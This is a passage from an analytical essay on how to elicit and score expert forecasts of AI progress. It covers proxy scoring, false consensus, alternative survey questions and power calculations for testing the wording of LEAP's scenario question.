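Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. That is a fairly good result for honesty, but these forecasters knew they were predicting other skilled forecasters and had two weeks to do it.

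### Scoring against a stand-in for the truth

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, ask forecasters for ordinary probabilities and score them against a proxy, which is an estimate of the true probability. If a forecaster reports y and the proxy turns out to be t, her score is

1 − (y − t)².

A forecaster scored by squared error against a proxy does best by reporting the value she expects the proxy to take on average. That value equals her own credence only if she thinks the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average whatever the true probability was. An unbiased proxy can still be wrong every time, as long as its errors balance out.

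For their proxy, Witkowski and colleagues took the crowd's mean forecast and pushed it away from 50%. A mean of 70%, for example, became 84%. They did this because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence. If two people independently find different reasons to say 70%, someone who knew both reasons would often be more confident than either of them.

They tested the method on forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme funded by American intelligence agencies. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, they tried to identify the better forecaster using 30 questions. They estimate that scoring against real outcomes identified the better forecaster 82% of the time, compared with 73% for scoring against the proxy. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes, probably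 because luck has a large effect on scores based on so few outcomes.

LEAP could immediately score forecasts for 2030 using a proxy made from the crowd's forecasts, but the crowd may be wrong in one direction. Todd compared AI forecasts with what happened and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated progress. A proxy made from their forecasts would have given worse scores to people who correctly expected more progress.

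Murphy cited reciprocal and proxy scoring to defend presenting the LEAP result as probabilities. But in both methods, people report probabilities, and the surveyor compares them with other people's probabilities. LEAP asked for vote shares and will compare them with votes, so neither method turns LEAP's answers into probabilities.

Both methods need only one question, but it must be a probability question instead of the one LEAP asked. The truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule need a second question, in which respondents give their own answer.

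LEAP will get something like that answer when its panel votes in 2030. If there were only two scenarios, forecasters who knew how the panel would vote in each case would always predict a vote share between the two possible results. So if they predicted on average that 23% of the panel would vote for rapid, and 30% then did, the surprisingly popular answer would be rapid, even though 70% of the panel had voted for the other scenario. Relying on this would be rash, because forecasters in 2025 had no experience of how such a panel votes. The institute would do better to ask the 2030 voters to predict each other's votes when they vote.

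### When people expect others to agree

People who hold an opinion or make a choice tend to think it is more common than other people do. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated that 33% would.

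A gap like this can come from correct reasoning, and only the part that goes beyond the evidence is bias. The members of the reluctant panel predicted 34% and 22% for the same vote, and both predictions followed from what they knew. The truth serum depends on that gap, since it rewards honesty only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's.

The bias of assuming that others agree can make a forecaster's belief easier to recover. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who assumes that everyone shares her estimate will report that estimate. Similarly, a LEAP respondent who assumes that the whole panel will judge the AI of 2030 as she does will predict a vote share equal to her own credence. But people make this assumption to different degrees. Two forecasters might both give the rapid scenario a 20% chance. If the first expects 95% of the panel to agree with her, whichever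 scenario she ends up choosing, she will predict that rapid gets 23% of the votes. If the second expects only 70% to agree, she will predict 38%. A reader who didn't know about this difference would think the second forecaster was far more optimistic about AI.

Strong bias can also mislead the surprisingly popular rule. Suppose the rapid scenario fits best, but its supporters on the reluctant panel predict that 80% will vote for it, instead of 34%. The average prediction then rises from 27% to 45%. The actual vote of 40% is lower than that, so the rule wrongly rejects rapid. Asking for both a belief and a prediction still lets researchers see how far people's predictions lean towards their own views.

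### titotal's three questions

titotal suggested replacing the LEAP question with a set that covers both. It asks each expert:

- for her own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress;
- for the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice;
- what percentage of the panel will agree with her if she judges in 2030 that progress was rapid, and the same for the other scenarios.

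The answers to the agreement question are the hit rates that readers of the LEAP results have to guess. If the institute also kept its vote-share question, it could compare the vote share each person predicts with the one her other answers imply. The table shows this comparison for four invented respondents and only two outcomes, rapid and not rapid.

| | Own probability of rapid | Panel agrees if rapid | Panel agrees if not rapid | Implied vote for rapid | Stated vote for rapid |
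|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 21% | 90% | 95% | 23% | 23% |
| Omar | 4% | 90% | 80% | 23% | 23% |
| Priya | 23% | 90% | 80% | 36% | 23% |
| Tom | 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Lena, Omar and Priya all gave the same answer to the LEAP question. Lena and Omar understood it, but Lena thinks rapid progress is about five times as likely as Omar does. Priya's answers conflict, probably because she gave her own probability when the survey asked about votes. Tom seems to have reported the most likely result (no votes for rapid) instead of the average.

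The plurality question provides another check. Omar expects 20% of the panel to vote for rapid if it doesn't fit best. If he thinks members err independently, he should expect a large panel to almost never choose the wrong scenario. He should then put the chance that rapid wins at about 4%, the same as his own probability that it fits best. If he answers 23%, he may have confused a 20% share of the votes with a 20% chance of winning. But 23% could also be what he believes, if he thinks panel members tend to make the same mistake together.

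There is a limit to how much of this the panel's errors can explain. An average vote of 20% is compatible with at most a 40% chance that half the panel or more votes for rapid, because a 40% chance of exactly half the votes already gives an average of 20%. Omar's answer can't consistently be higher than

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 40% = 42%.

If he answers 60%, he has made a mistake somewhere, and the institute could ask him to look at his answers again.

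With three scenarios, the agreement question covers how many panelists will choose the right scenario but not how the rest will divide between the other two. For example, a forecaster might give slow 28%, moderate 54% and rapid 18%, and expect 75%, 70% and 70% of the panel to choose correctly in those three cases. Rapid's expected share of the votes is then 13% if it gets none of the mistaken votes, and 36% if it gets all of those cast when slow or moderate is right. To find out which share she expects, the survey would have to ask for the full response matrix, which is three percentages for each scenario instead of one.

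titotal notes that the institute can score the plurality and agreement questions. Scoring the agreement question is harder than it looks, because it depends on what the forecaster herself decides in 2030. Someone who knew how the panel had voted could choose the verdict that made her earlier answer look best. The institute would have to record her own verdict before it released the results, and a prize might still tempt her to misreport it.

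### Asking the panel about the present

The institute could learn how its panel votes before 2030 by asking panelists every December which of the three scenarios best matches the AI of that year. If almost everyone agreed that the slow scenario was still the closest, but 5% chose rapid, the 5% would be an estimate of the false-alarm rate when slow fits best. With about 340 experts, the estimate's standard error would be a little over one percentage point.

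A decoded credence depends heavily on this rate. The rate used has to be the one forecasters expect, so the annual votes would help only if forecasters had seen them. The institute should therefore publish each vote's result before the next round of forecasts.

An annual vote can't produce the whole matrix. Until rapid progress has happened, the votes give no direct evidence of how people would vote after it, and in a borderline year nobody can say which votes are mistakes. 2026 might be such a year, ending with AI that proves famous conjectures and robots that may still struggle with a dishwasher. A split vote that December would show how differently panelists weigh the two. To fill in the missing columns, researchers could ask panelists to classify short accounts of imaginary years, some with clearly rapid progress and some close to the boundary. This would probably underestimate their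 disagreement, because people may judge written accounts more consistently than they judge the real world.

### Randomly assigned wordings

To find out whether the wording of the LEAP question changed the answers, the institute could give half of its experts the vote-share question and the other half the direct probability question. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average in their views about AI. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

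n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The middle half of LEAP's expert answers for rapid ran from 10% to 30%, which in a bell curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes

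2 × 7.84 × (15 / 5)² = 141

people per group. LEAP has enough experts for two groups of that size. It doesn't have enough superforecasters, because with 30 in each group the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 11 points. With the public, at 700 in each group, it could detect about 2 points.

If the averages differed, the institute would know that the vote-share result can't be used as a probability. If they didn't, the experts might have expected the panel's errors to cancel out, or they might have ignored the panel and answered both questions with their own credences.

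A further experiment could separate forecasters who predict the vote from those who give their own credence. The institute could ask everyone the vote-share question after telling them the result of a real trial vote. A random half would hear about a trial in which 5% of panelists wrongly chose rapid, and the other half about one in which 20% did. A forecaster who has a 20% credence in rapid, and expects 90% of panelists to choose it if it is correct, should predict 22% after hearing the first figure and 34% after hearing the second. Someone giving her own credence should answer 20% either way. So if the average answers of the two halves differed by 6 points instead of 12, about half of the respondents were probably predicting votes.

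Asking everyone both questions would take fewer people, because each person's general optimism or pessimism about AI would affect both answers. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 42 people would be enough to detect the 5-point difference. But people who have just given one number may repeat it to seem consistent. The institute could randomise the order of the questions, compare the first answers between the two groups, and use the second answers to see how individuals' beliefs and predictions are related.

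*Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes an earlier test of this kind, a pilot that asked for forecasts of three development economics studies and randomly varied the format, including the units and whether people typed a number or moved a slider. Most of the changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP was already testing the effects of framing and of how it collected answers, and would share more later. The institute doesn't seem to have published a test of the scenario question's wording since then.

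### The cost to respondents

The LEAP question asked for three numbers. titotal's set asks for nine, and replacing the agreement question with a full response matrix would raise that to 15. The extra numbers would add to the survey burden that worried Murphy, but most of the work is reading the scenarios, which people would do only once.

titotal was willing to drop either the plurality question or the agreement question. For most respondents, the agreement question is the better one to drop. The plurality question gives the institute a probability that it can score against a single clear result, and its wording has already worked in the economists' survey. The institute could put the agreement question, with the full split of votes, to a random quarter of its experts. With about 85 people and a standard deviation of 15 points, it would know the average expected hit rate to within about 3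 points either way. That wouldn't reveal what any other individual expected of the panel, but individuals' own probabilities would no longer depend on it.

One drawback of the direct question is that respondents may be reluctant to admit their own views. A commenter on titotal's essay pointed out that surveyors often ask about other people for this reason. An employee of an AI company might be more comfortable predicting that colleagues will call progress slow than saying so herself. LEAP could reduce this reluctance by promising not to link answers to names, and could look for it by checking whether people from industry give noticeably different answers about themselves and about their peers.
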